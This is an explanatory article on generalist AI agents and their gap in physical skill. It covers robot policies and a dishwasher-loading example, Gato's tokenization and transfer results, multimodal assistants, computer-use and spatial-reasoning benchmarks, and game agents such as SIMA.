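# Generalist AI agents beyond text and the gap in physical skill

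## What a generalist agent is and what physical skill requires

A generalist agent is a single AI model that can perform many kinds of tasks, often using several kinds of input and output. The same model might answer a question about a photograph, play a video game, click through a website and move a robot arm. DeepMind's Gato (2022) is a well-known early example. The older practice in robotics is to train a separate model for each robot and each task, which takes a lot of new data every time. *Octo* (2024), the paper that introduced an open-source robot model of the same name, points out that these separate models usually generalize poorly beyond their training data.

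Generalist models have so far advanced much further with text and images than with physical objects. The gap is easier to understand if you know how a robot turns camera images into movement and how many things have to go right for it to put one cup into a dishwasher.

### The loop of observation and action

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a new observation that reflects what the action changed. A policy chooses the action. It is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in the observation o_t at time step t and outputs the action a_t. *SPACE* (2026), a paper on training one policy with data from different robots, gives a typical o_t for a robot arm: the position and orientation of the gripper, a camera image, and an instruction in words. The action a_t is normally a command to a controller, which converts it into joint movements.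 Arms often move less than the command specifies, so the policy has to command more movement than the task needs.

A chatbot also runs in a loop, but the conversation doesn't change while the model computes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that a robot's body and surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation. A target that was correct when the camera took the picture can be wrong by the time the arm gets there.

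For this reason, real robots rarely run one loop. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone. Its software detects objects about 30 times a second, updates a 3D map about twice a second and plans a path about 10 times a second, while the flight controller corrects the motors about 200 times a second. Each part uses the latest output of the others. Newer systems merge several of these parts into one network, but Gammelli and colleagues argue that the robot still needs all of these abilities. Large networks are also slow, so many policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, all at once. The arm keeps moving while the network computes, but the last movements in the chunk are based on an old observation.

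### A cup into a dishwasher

Take a cup in a sink full of dishes, and a robot arm with a two-finger gripper beside an open dishwasher.

To grip the cup, the robot has to recognise it in the image and determine where the handle is, how far away the rim is, and what lies behind the cup. An image can show the cup's shape but leave its mass, its friction and its contact with the next dish uncertain. Gao and colleagues point out that a small push can resolve such uncertainties.

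Then the task needs a plan. The planner is the part of the system that chooses the steps: pull out the rack, move the bowl aside, pick up the cup, turn it upside down, and set it between the prongs. A language model can write this list. Each step also has to suit the body that will carry it out. Roboticists use the word "affordance" for what a given body can do with the objects in front of it. A five-fingered hand can hook the cup's handle, but a two-finger gripper may have to pinch the rim.

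Reaching is a geometry problem. Research arms commonly have seven degrees of freedom, meaning independent movements. The system has to find joint angles that bring the gripper to the cup's rim without driving the elbow into the tap. As the arm gets close, it may block the camera's view of the cup.

Grasping involves more than closing the fingers. In his lecture notes *Robotic Manipulation* (2020), the MIT roboticist Tedrake describes how a person takes a plate from a stack in the sink by tipping it up, then sliding it along the fingers and against the other dishes until the grip is good. This contact begins well before the person is holding the plate, and it helps produce the grasp. Tedrake thinks that today's robots avoid collisions too much and so lose this help. A closed gripper also doesn't show that the robot is holding the object, because the fingers may have closed on nothing.

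*Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, an announcement from the humanoid robot company Figure, puts the tolerance for placing a dish in the rack at about a centimetre. According to Tedrake, people loosen their grip on a plate, bring it in at an angle, deliberately touch one side of the slot, and let the plate rotate into position. This is cleverer than the obvious method of lining the plate up exactly and lowering it, because the plate ends up in the right place without very exact hand movements.

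Now suppose the cup is wet and starts to slide. *In good hands* (Billard, 2024, *Science*) lists steadying a slipping package among the tasks that need a response within milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, so the slip may be well under way before the next picture arrives, and a large network then needs more time to process it. The correction has to come from a faster loop that uses touch or force, unless the first grip is good enough that no correction is needed.

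If the cup does drop, the robot has to notice and work out what to do. Gao and colleagues use a missed grasp on a cup as a running example, and they stress that the miss can have several causes. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable for that shape, or the arm may have moved too late. Each cause calls for a different fix. The old plan may also be useless, since it assumed an upright cup and the cup is now lying on its side under a pan.

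### Where a policy comes from

For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote a robot's policy themselves, using equations that described the arm and its surroundings. The tutorial *Robot Learning* (2025) describes a shift to policies that a neural network learns from data.

A token is a small unit of data that a neural network handles as a list of numbers, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image, or a joint angle rounded to one of a fixed set of values. A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences of tokens. Each layer updates every token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens in the sequence, and the network learns the weighting in training. Since text, images and movements can all become tokens, one transformer can in principle handle all of them.

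Pretraining is a first, long round of training on large and varied data, for instance to predict the next token in web text. Fine-tuning trains the same model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Octo, for example, is a robot-control transformer pretrained on 800,000 recorded robot demonstrations. Other laboratories can fine-tune it for sensors and types of command that the original data lacked.

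In imitation learning, an agent learns a policy by observing and copying one or more proficient agents, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) calls the expert. For robots, the expert is often a person who steers the arm by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the observations and commands. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, turns each recorded moment into a training example that pairs an observation with the command the policy should output. Its weakness is that a small error takes the arm into a position that no demonstration contains. Gao and colleagues cite a test of six versions of a policy for a Google robot, in which how closely a version matched the recorded commands correlated only weakly with its success on the real robot (r = 0.31).

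Reinforcement learning does not require an expert. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward it can expect over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) gives this as the standard objective. The agent needs a great many attempts, and each one on a real robot takes time and may break something, so much of the practice takes place in simulation. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* reports that friction, soft materials and odd lighting can cause a policy that worked in simulation to fail on a real robot.

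### Three kinds of breadth

People call a model "general" for three different reasons, and the word hides which one they mean.

Figure reports that its Helix model folded towels and sorted packages before it loaded dishwashers, all with the same design. It also reports that each new task required new data, so the company expanded the model's range one task at a time.

A model that takes text, images and speech as input and can respond in any of the three is broad in the kinds of input and output it handles, but it may never have moved a physical object.

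A model may instead control many bodies. Roboticists call each body, with its own sensors and joints, an embodiment. RT-X, an earlier model that *Octo* cites, follows natural-language instructions on five different robots, but all its tasks are manipulation, which is a fairly narrow range of work.

Success in one of these respects is weak evidence about the others. Working across different bodies poses a problem with no close parallel in text, where a sentence means the same on any screen. The same command can produce different movements on two robots, and a motion that is easy for one arm may be impossible for another. A model that can identify a cup and what should be done with it may still have to learn how to pick it up with a new gripper.

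### Walking, navigation and manipulation

Physical skill also includes several different abilities. Locomotion is moving the body without falling over, and navigation is finding a way from one place to another. MIT's *Introduction* (2025), the opening lecture of a course on manipulation, quotes the usual definition of manipulation, by Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Matt Mason: "an agent's control of its environment through selective contact". A walking robot mostly touches just the floor, at a few points, while a robot that loads a dishwasher has to change the state of other objects and constantly makes and breaks contact with them.

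Popular videos of robots dancing or doing parkour are therefore evidence about locomotion. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor, but very slowly when it grasps car parts. Reinforcement learning in simulation has greatly improved walking, but when Quanta asked two developers of leading humanoids, neither would say that their robot could handle every staircase or every door. Mason, quoted in Discover, calls the difficulty of manipulation the number one lesson of robotics, and says this is counterintuitive because almost every human is good at manipulation.

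Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find intellectually hard, such as playing chess or passing tests, have been comparatively easy for computers, while perceiving a room and moving around in it, which small children do without apparent effort, have been very hard.

Some sceptics infer from this that present AI is narrow, even if it can handle a wide range of text tasks. They reason that a generally intelligent system would learn ordinary physical chores roughly as people do, so a system that can write essays but can't load a dishwasher has a collection of special skills rather than general intelligence.

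### How to read a robot result

Any argument based on what robots can or can't do depends on robot tests, which are often small, and researchers vary greatly in how much they disclose about them.

A robot's success rate is hard to measure precisely without many trials. If a robot succeeds at a rate S over n independent trials, the standard error is √(S(1−S)/n), and the 95% margin is roughly twice that. With 10 trials and a success rate near 50%, the true rate could lie about 30 points to either side. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tests, gives this warning about its own results for single tasks. With 20 trials the margin is about 22 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that a ten-point margin requires about 100 trials on the real robot for each reported rate. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 83%. Comparing two policies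 takes more trials still. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes roughly 356 trials of each.

Success rates also depend on what counted as success. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, report that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while setting it down. Two called it a failure and one a success. Some laboratories report the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task, while others give partial credit, and the two numbers can differ considerably. Suppose a robot completes each of six stages of the cup task 95% of the time and stops at its first failure. It finishes the whole task in about 74% of trials, but a score that awards a sixth for each completed stage averages about 84%.

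Partial credit can, however, show where a policy fails, which a success rate alone would hide. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies on flipping a pancake and serving it on a plate. One finished the task in only 4 of 23 trials (17%), but it flipped the pancake in all 23 and mostly failed to lift it afterwards. Graded scores also provide more information per trial. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 pass-or-fail trials. But a partial-credit score misleads readers who mistake it for a success rate.

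A robot's success can also depend on its setting. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it succeeded in 0 of 8 trials from the same starting positions. Researchers call a result zero-shot when the robot had no training examples from the test condition, but the term means little unless they say whether the task, the place, the objects or the robot was new. More trials in the kitchen where the robot trained don't show that it can work in another kitchen. Likewise, support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects were tested, because a hundred trials with one new cup are evidence only about that cup.

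Moving slowly is one way robots get around their poor control of force, so a robot that succeeds slowly may be using a method that would fail at human speed. Videos of robots often play faster than real time, so a careful report states how long the task took.

Finally, a person may have helped the robot by resetting the scene, stepping in after a failure or steering it outright. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid from the company 1X. According to DroneXL (2025), NEO took five minutes to load a few dishes into a dishwasher and over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes Stern's disclosure that a person with a virtual-reality headset was controlling it. The test is therefore evidence about NEO's body and its remote-control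 system, but not about how well a policy would run it.

One successful run without human help shows that a robot can do a task, but not how reliably. Figure's newer system, Helix 02, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute demonstration, performing 61 actions in a row without human intervention, but The Decoder noted that there was no data on error rates. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) judges robots by reliability, speed, cost and how well they adapt to new conditions. It warns that a robot that seems to have solved a task in a demonstration may be brittle in deployment.

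## One network for text, images, sound and actions

Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022, was unusual because a single network with one set of weights captioned images, held rudimentary conversations, played Atari games and stacked blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato is a transformer, and a transformer's design doesn't specify what a token stands for. The first step is to put sentences, camera images and joint angles into one sequence, which the network can then learn to continue as a language model continues text.

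### From a joint angle to a token

Text is easy to turn into whole numbers. A tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000, and each piece has a number from 0 to 31,999. Button presses in a game are already whole numbers.

Gato cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and arranges them row by row, like words on a page. A small image network turns each patch directly into a vector (a list of numbers), without first assigning it a vocabulary number. This vector is the same length as the one for a piece of a word, and the transformer processes both the same way.

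Joint readings are more awkward, because an angle can take any value and a vocabulary can't be infinite. Gato first compresses the reading x with a logarithm:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(|x|μ + 1) / log(Mμ + 1), with μ = 100 and M = 256

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x. For a joint at 2 radians, about 115 degrees, the top of the fraction is log(201) = 5.303 and the bottom is log(25,601) = 10.150, so F(2) = 0.5225. Gato then divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 0. The compressed reading falls at (0.5225 + 1)/2 × 1,024 ≈ 779.5, which is in bin 779. Finally, Gato adds 32,000 to keep the number distinct from those used for text, so the joint angle becomes token 32,779.

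Gato uses a logarithm because sensors differ widely in scale. The formula accepts readings up to 256 in either direction. If Gato divided that range into 1,024 equal bins without compressing it, each bin would be half a unit wide. An elbow angle would then be recorded only to the nearest half radian (29 degrees), which is too coarse to control an arm well. With the logarithm, a bin is about 0.0002 wide near zero and about 0.04 wide near 2, but large readings are recorded more coarsely than they would be with equal bins. Commands to the joints already lie between −1 and 1, so Gato bins them without compression.

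Each time step then becomes a run of tokens in a fixed order: any text, the image patches, the sensor readings, a separator, and the action. If a robot supplies one image of 64 by 64 pixels (16 patches) and 14 sensor readings, and takes 7 commands, one step uses 16 + 14 + 1 + 7 = 38 tokens. Gato can attend to 1,024 tokens at a time, enough for the last 26 steps, which is less than three seconds at ten steps a second.

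### What the network learns to predict

Gato trains by predicting the next token, but DeepMind scores only some of its predictions. For one sequence, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −Σ m_l · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

where s_l is the token at position l, p is the probability the network gave to it after seeing everything before it, and m_l is a mask. The mask is 1 if the token is text or an action, and 0 if it is an image patch or a sensor reading. If the network gave the recorded action a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 1% it adds 4.6. Gato therefore uses camera images as evidence but never practises predicting them, which is also why it can describe a picture and can't draw one.

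For control tasks, this is behaviour cloning applied to hundreds of tasks at once. The recordings came largely from specialist agents that were already good at a single task or group of tasks. The loss depends only on the probability of the recorded bin, so the network has to learn from data that neighbouring bins, such as 779 and 780, mean similar movements. This also applies to robot models that bin their actions.

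The same robot arm and blocks might be used for several tasks, and the first image isn't enough to identify the right one. DeepMind therefore prompted Gato with actions instead of words. During training, a quarter of the sequences began with part of another recording of the same task. In use, Gato receives a successful demonstration, followed by the live observation. It picks an action one token at a time, software converts the tokens into commands, and the next observation is added to the end of the sequence.

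DeepMind had to fine-tune Gato to teach it new tasks. Ideally, a demonstration in the prompt would also have taught it a new task, much as a language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples. DeepMind found this infeasible because a recorded demonstration takes up so many tokens that too little of it fits in Gato's memory.

### What Gato could do

Gato has 1.18 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That was small even in 2022, when Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion. DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

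DeepMind trained Gato on 604 tasks. According to *A Generalist Agent*, a LessWrong discussion named after DeepMind's paper, Gato scored above 50% of the expert's level on more than 450 of them, about three-quarters. A score of 0% is what an agent gets by acting at random, and 100% is the score of the expert whose recordings Gato learned from. Half the expert's score can be quite a weak performance, and it isn't a success rate of the kind reported for robots. Most of the tasks were simulated.

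In the test on a real robot, an arm had to stack one oddly shaped block on another, using five sets of shapes that were absent from the training data. Gato succeeded in 50.2% of trials on average, and an earlier policy that DeepMind had trained only for stacking succeeded in 49%. Each set of shapes had 200 trials, or 1,000 in all, which gives Gato's average a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between the two is within the margin of error. Gato's success rate ranged from 24.5% on the hardest set of shapes to 76.5% on the easiest. When the test shapes did appear in the training data, an earlier version of Gato reached 75.6%, against 74.6% for the stacking-only policy.

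So learning to chat and play games didn't ruin the arm's stacking, but it didn't visibly improve it either. The downside of training on many tasks is clearer in Atari, where Gato beat the average human score on 23 games, while a network of the same size that DeepMind trained only on Atari did so on 44 of 51. DeepMind took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. It also suggests that the network was too small to learn all its tasks well.

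### Did one skill help another?

A general model is more interesting if its skills transfer, meaning that practice on some tasks makes a different one easier to learn. A model that has learned 604 skills separately is still general, but it will start from nothing on the 605th.

DeepMind tested this by keeping four tasks out of the training data: swinging up a pole on a cart, an assembly task for a simulated arm, collecting apples in a 3D maze, and the Atari game Boxing. It then fine-tuned a 364-million-parameter version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. It compared four starting points: a network pretrained on all the remaining data, one pretrained only on other tasks from the same family, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with no pretraining.

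On the pole and assembly tasks, pretraining on everything worked best, and pretraining only on tasks from the same family came second. Pretraining only on text and images didn't help on the pole task and hurt performance on the assembly task, which isn't very surprising, since neither task involved images. In the maze, pretraining on other mazes was enough to come close to the maximum score, and text and images did help. DeepMind's explanation is that the maze looks somewhat like a natural scene, so what the network learned from captioning photographs helped somewhat. On Boxing, none of the pretraining helped, and the network without it seemed to do best.

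Pretraining had its largest effect on the real robot arm. In all of Gato's pretraining data for stacking, the robot put the red block on the blue one. DeepMind spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green. After fine-tuning on them, Gato succeeded in 60% of trials, while a network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded in 0.5%. Gato's fine-tuning also included some simulated demonstrations of the new task, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap, but such a large gap is hard to explain without it.

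Most of this is transfer between similar tasks. An arm that can stack a red block on a blue one can already reach, grip and release, so it mainly needs to learn which block to pick up. The only evidence that captions or conversation helped with physical control comes from one maze task in a simulator. The other results can be explained well enough by the network storing what it learned for each task. A commenter in another copy of the LessWrong discussion, *A Generalist Agent*, concluded much the same, saying that if you can build specialist agents for hundreds or thousands of tasks, making one general agent is now straightforward, because you can convert all their data to tokens and train one model on it.

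Storing so many skills in one network was still notable, because neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* points out that Gato mastered Space Invaders without losing the ability to chat. But the training method needs an expert for every task. The LessWrong post made this point about 255 tasks in DeepMind's 3D maze environment, where Gato came close to the expert on more than 200. Gato had trained on recordings of an agent that could already do the tasks, and the post called it "unclear" whether Gato could have learned a new one without such recordings.

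### The argument over scale

Nando de Freitas, a co-author of the Gato paper, tweeted that "the game is over", according to MIT Technology Review's *The Hype Around DeepMind's New AI Model Misses What's Actually Cool* (2022). He meant that the path from Gato to artificial general intelligence was now clear, and that the remaining work was to scale up with bigger models, more data and more efficient computation. His co-authors Jackie Kay and Scott Reed were more careful when a reporter asked them about his claim.

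There was some evidence for his view. DeepMind trained Gato at three sizes (79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters), and the larger networks did consistently better after the same amount of training data. They also adapted to simulated stacking with fewer demonstrations. But three sizes provide little basis for extrapolation, and the first result concerns tasks that were in the training data, so it is better evidence of how much a bigger network can store than of how it would handle something new.

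In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles". He objected to the claim that the hard problems were already solved, but not to the research itself, since nobody yet knows how to build a system as flexible as a person. According to The Decoder's summary, he argued that Gato and the large language models of the time all mixed moments of brilliance with absolute incomprehension, and that a person who made such errors would worry us.

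Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagrees with Marcus about many things, but O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* reports that he also thought some fundamental concepts were missing and that nobody yet knew what they were. The article suggests that the disagreement was partly about words. Humans have limited expertise in many areas and deep expertise in a few, so a system with limited expertise in 604 tasks might be a step towards something human-like without being generally intelligent.

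*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review by researchers who work on agents with bodies, makes a narrower criticism that fits DeepMind's own numbers better than any of these. It says that the point of a generalist is to carry knowledge over between tasks and kinds of data, and that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework. The review predicted that larger models and a better formulation of the problem would change this.

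Later researchers mostly started with models that other people had already pretrained on text and images. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) notes this shift and identifies the computation needed to train a general policy from scratch as the bottleneck. A robot policy built on a pretrained model can start out already knowing a lot about what cups are and where people keep them. Gato had to learn this in the same small network that was learning to play Atari games.

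### Assistants that see, hear and speak

They build on multimodal assistants, which can answer questions about a photograph, for example. These assistants have two main designs, which differ in when the network first receives images.

In the older design, engineers attach an image encoder to a finished language model. The encoder is a separate network, often one trained to match pictures with their captions, that turns an image into a few hundred vectors. A small connecting network, the projector, converts these to the length of the language model's token vectors, and the language model then processes them as if they were words. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023, the projector was at first a single matrix. LLaVA's developers froze the encoder and the language model and trained only that matrix on captioned images, then fine-tuned the matrix and the language model together on questions and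 answers about pictures. Audio works in much the same way, with an encoder that turns short slices of sound into vectors.

Connecting an existing image encoder to an existing language model costs little, because the expensive training has already been done. But the language model can use only the information the encoder passes on. An encoder trained on captions is likely to capture that there's a cup on the table, but less likely to capture that its handle points away from the camera, since few captions mention that.

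The other design trains one network on text, images and often sound from the beginning, as DeepMind did with Gato, but with a far larger network. Meta's Chameleon (2024) goes furthest in treating images as text. A separate network turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 codes from a fixed list of 8,192, and the transformer learns from mixed sequences of words and codes. With this design, nothing has to be added later, and the network can learn links between words and visual detail throughout its training. However, it requires a full training run, and training on such mixed data can be unstable.

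Understanding an image and producing one are separate abilities. A model with an attached image encoder may accept pictures as input but output only text. Chameleon can output image codes, which a decoder turns into pixels. Other systems pass the language model's output to a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains.

Speech has the same split. An assistant can speak using three models in sequence. The first transcribes the user's voice, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads the reply aloud. OpenAI's first voice mode for ChatGPT worked this way. The language model received only a transcript, so it couldn't detect a sarcastic tone or a second speaker, and it couldn't produce laughter. With GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI trained one network on text, images and audio together. Such a model can directly predict short codes for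 sound, which a decoder turns into a waveform.

The same network can also output actions. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes GEA, an agent that starts as a multimodal language model and learns to control simulated robots, play video games and operate user interfaces. Its developers first trained it on examples of successful behaviour. This produced a capable agent, but the examples were too uniform, and it seldom recovered from its own mistakes. According to *OmniActor* (2025), which surveys such agents, GEA's training therefore also includes reinforcement learning, which exposes the agent to the consequences of its errors. In one simulated test, where a mobile robot has to pick up an object, GEA succeeded 83% of the time in scenes it had not seen. It did better than a policy with direct access to the simulator's internal state, which a camera cannot provide.

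GEA's developers argue that a single agent may outperform separate ones because the domains resemble each other. *OmniActor* mentions a related model, NaviMaster, based on the similar idea that moving through a building and moving through menus both follow the same loop of observation and action. Almost any task follows that loop, including those on which Gato showed no transfer, so the shared format alone isn't enough to predict how much training on one task will help with another.

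### Turning clicks into tokens

General-purpose assistants have practised operating a computer more than any other kind of action. The model receives a screenshot and outputs text that names an action, and the harness carries it out. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper from the research group XLANG Lab that introduced a benchmark of the same name, describes two versions of this interface. Claude models call a ready-made computer-use tool, while the other models write short lines of Python for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard.

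To press a "Submit" button, for example, a model might write pyautogui.click(812, 440). The tokenizer splits this into ordinary text tokens, such as the word "click", a bracket and the digits. The harness runs the line, which clicks 812 pixels from the left of the screen and 440 from the top, and after a three-second pause the model gets a new screenshot. Gato would have needed bins for the coordinates, whereas a language model writes them as text and can use what it learned from years of code on the web.

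A model can easily write down a screen coordinate, but choosing the right one used to be much harder. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate one small item on a crowded, high-resolution screen. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports that Astra scored 92.7% without extra tools and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%.

AI agents can now complete most short computer tasks too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows success rates rising from roughly 12% to 66.3% on the original OSWorld benchmark, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. The higher figure is within six points of human performance. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a cleaned-up version of the benchmark.

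OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's guide, find receipts in an email account, check them against a bank statement, notice a new email that changes the claim, and ask the user about a discrepancy before submitting. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on software for such agents, defines two scores for these tasks. Full completion counts only tasks with a perfect final score of 1, while the partial score averages the credit over all tasks.

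The June 2026 results, with up to 500 steps per task, show how far apart these two numbers can be:

| Model | Actions per step | Full completion | Partial score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% |
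| Kimi 2.6 | one | 4.6% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. With only 108 tasks, the margin of error on a 20% completion rate is about eight points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. That margin is too small to explain the gap between earning half the credit and completing a fifth of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes.

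*OSWorld 2.0* attributes the failures mainly to agents that dropped a stated constraint, missed information that arrived halfway, guessed when they should have asked, or never checked the result, rather than to clumsy clicking. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. Many actions weren't clicks. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its budget to code, files and other programmatic routes, and Opus 4.7 about 37%. A high score on this benchmark is therefore only partly evidence that a model can see a screen and act on it. The agents in *LongHorizon-Harness* also combined mouse actions with typed system commands, so their scores are hard to compare with those of agents that only point and click.

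By September 2026 the partial scores were higher. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't directly comparable with June's 54.8%, because they come from a later version of the benchmark and cover only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model fully completed. In June a partial score of about 55% corresponded to completing a fifth of the tasks, so Astra may complete far fewer than 72.6% of them.

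Acting on a computer is also easier than acting in the physical world. A button usually stays where it is during the three-second pause, and clicking it takes no particular force. In only 6 of the 108 tasks does the screen keep changing between the screenshot and the action, as when a pop-up moves around, whereas a robot at a sink normally has to act while its surroundings change.

### What models understand about space

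The robot at the sink must also locate objects, and the assistants' visual ability is uneven. Stanford HAI reports that a Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. Reading a clock requires seeing which hand is longer and exactly where each one points, but it takes no advanced reasoning.

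Broader tests show a similar pattern. *Show, Don't Tell* (July 2026) introduced SpatialGen-Bench, on which people score 87.8% overall and GPT-5.4, answering in text, scores 61.0%. The paper groups its tasks into four abilities. GPT-5.4 trails people by 18 points on interaction (69.7% against 87.6%) and by 41 points on what the paper calls understanding (44.3% against 85.7%). The widest gap between people and the best model on any single task is 51 points, on a task about perspective. The paper concludes that the main weakness is in keeping track of how objects relate and converting a scene from one viewpoint to another, more than in long chains of reasoning. A robot with one camera on its wrist and another above the counter has to make that conversion constantly. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, so the gap may have narrowed.

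Extra training on spatial problems helps, but the gains may be narrow. VSI-Bench has over 5,000 questions about scanned indoor spaces, some multiple-choice and some with numerical answers, for which near misses earn partial credit. *SpatialMind* (November 2026) reports that a specialised model with 10 billion parameters scores 72.3, the best so far for models of about that size. The model also came first in its size group on four of six spatial benchmarks. On SpatialGen-Bench, however, July's specialised models had uneven scores. One of them, SpaceR, scored 53.2% on reasoning but 37.4% on interaction, and was well behind the general-purpose GPT-5.4 overall. The specialised models had improved at selected skills without becoming good at spatial tasks in general, similar to what happened with Gato's held-out tasks.

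*From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026), another test with similar results, covers the function of objects as well as their position. Function here is close to what roboticists mean by affordance. In open-source models, skill at mathematics problems with diagrams carries over only to a limited extent to questions about real rooms and objects. For example, a model that can work out an angle in a drawn triangle may still be poor at working out which knob controls which burner.

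Most of these tests supply the model with its evidence. Even *Spatial4D-Bench* (2026), which has about 40,000 questions and includes changes over time, uses questions with set answers. *SpatialWorld* (2026) argues that this is too passive, because an agent in a real room has to look around, revise its idea of the layout and decide what to do next. Its benchmark places fifteen multimodal agents in simulated 3D environments they weren't specifically trained for, with only a first-person view. If a cup is hidden behind a pan, the agent has to think of looking there. But the agent still gives its decisions as high-level steps in words, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it could physically grasp the cup.

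## Agents that play many video games

The agents in the SpatialWorld benchmark only had to name their next step. An agent that plays a video game also has to carry it out by pressing the right keys at the right time, often while the screen keeps changing. That makes games a middle case between operating a desktop and operating a robot.

A single agent can play games it wasn't built for because most games share a few kinds of controls. The agent receives the same picture as a human player and outputs key presses, mouse movements or gamepad signals. Developers can therefore connect it to a new game without changing its inputs or outputs, although the agent still has to work out what each key does in that game.

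### From one network per game to recorded play

DeepMind's DQN (2013) learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, using the game's score as the reward and a separate network for each game. Reinforcement learning later produced AlphaStar for StarCraft II and OpenAI Five for Dota 2. Both played extremely well, but *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla et al., 2026) describes such agents as narrow, expensive to train and dependent on specialised simulators that few games have.

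Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, and an open-world game such as Minecraft doesn't award points for building a good shelter. Copying recorded play avoids this problem. Gato learned its Atari games from recordings of specialist agents, but someone has to train those agents first. People have posted an enormous amount of their own play online, but the videos normally don't show which keys the player pressed. OpenAI's VPT (2022) inferred the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates the player's action at each moment from the frames before and after it. OpenAI labelled 70,000 hours of video this way, all from Minecraft.

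### SIMA

DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) follows instructions in many games. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained it by behaviour cloning on human play from more than ten 3D environments, including commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3. SIMA takes screen images and an instruction such as "collect wood", and outputs eight keyboard-and-mouse actions at a time. Most of its training covered tasks that take less than about ten seconds.

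Commercial games keep running while the network computes an action, so an action that suited the last frame may arrive too late. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore paired each training frame with actions the player took slightly later, and SIMA learned to output the action that would be right by the time it reached the game.

Another problem is that an agent can seem to follow instructions while ignoring them. If the screen shows a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, cutting the carrot is a good guess whatever the user typed. SIMA therefore calculates its policy twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

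π_CFG = π(image, instruction) + λ · [π(image, instruction) − π(image)]

Here π stands for the raw scores the network gives to possible actions, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the instruction is to put the knife away. Cutting scores 3.0 with or without the instruction, while putting the knife away scores 2.5 with it and 0.5 without it. Without the correction, SIMA would cut, because that action has the higher score. With λ = 1, the correction adds the 2.0 difference to the score for putting the knife away, raising it to 4.5. Cutting stays at 3.0, so SIMA puts the knife away.

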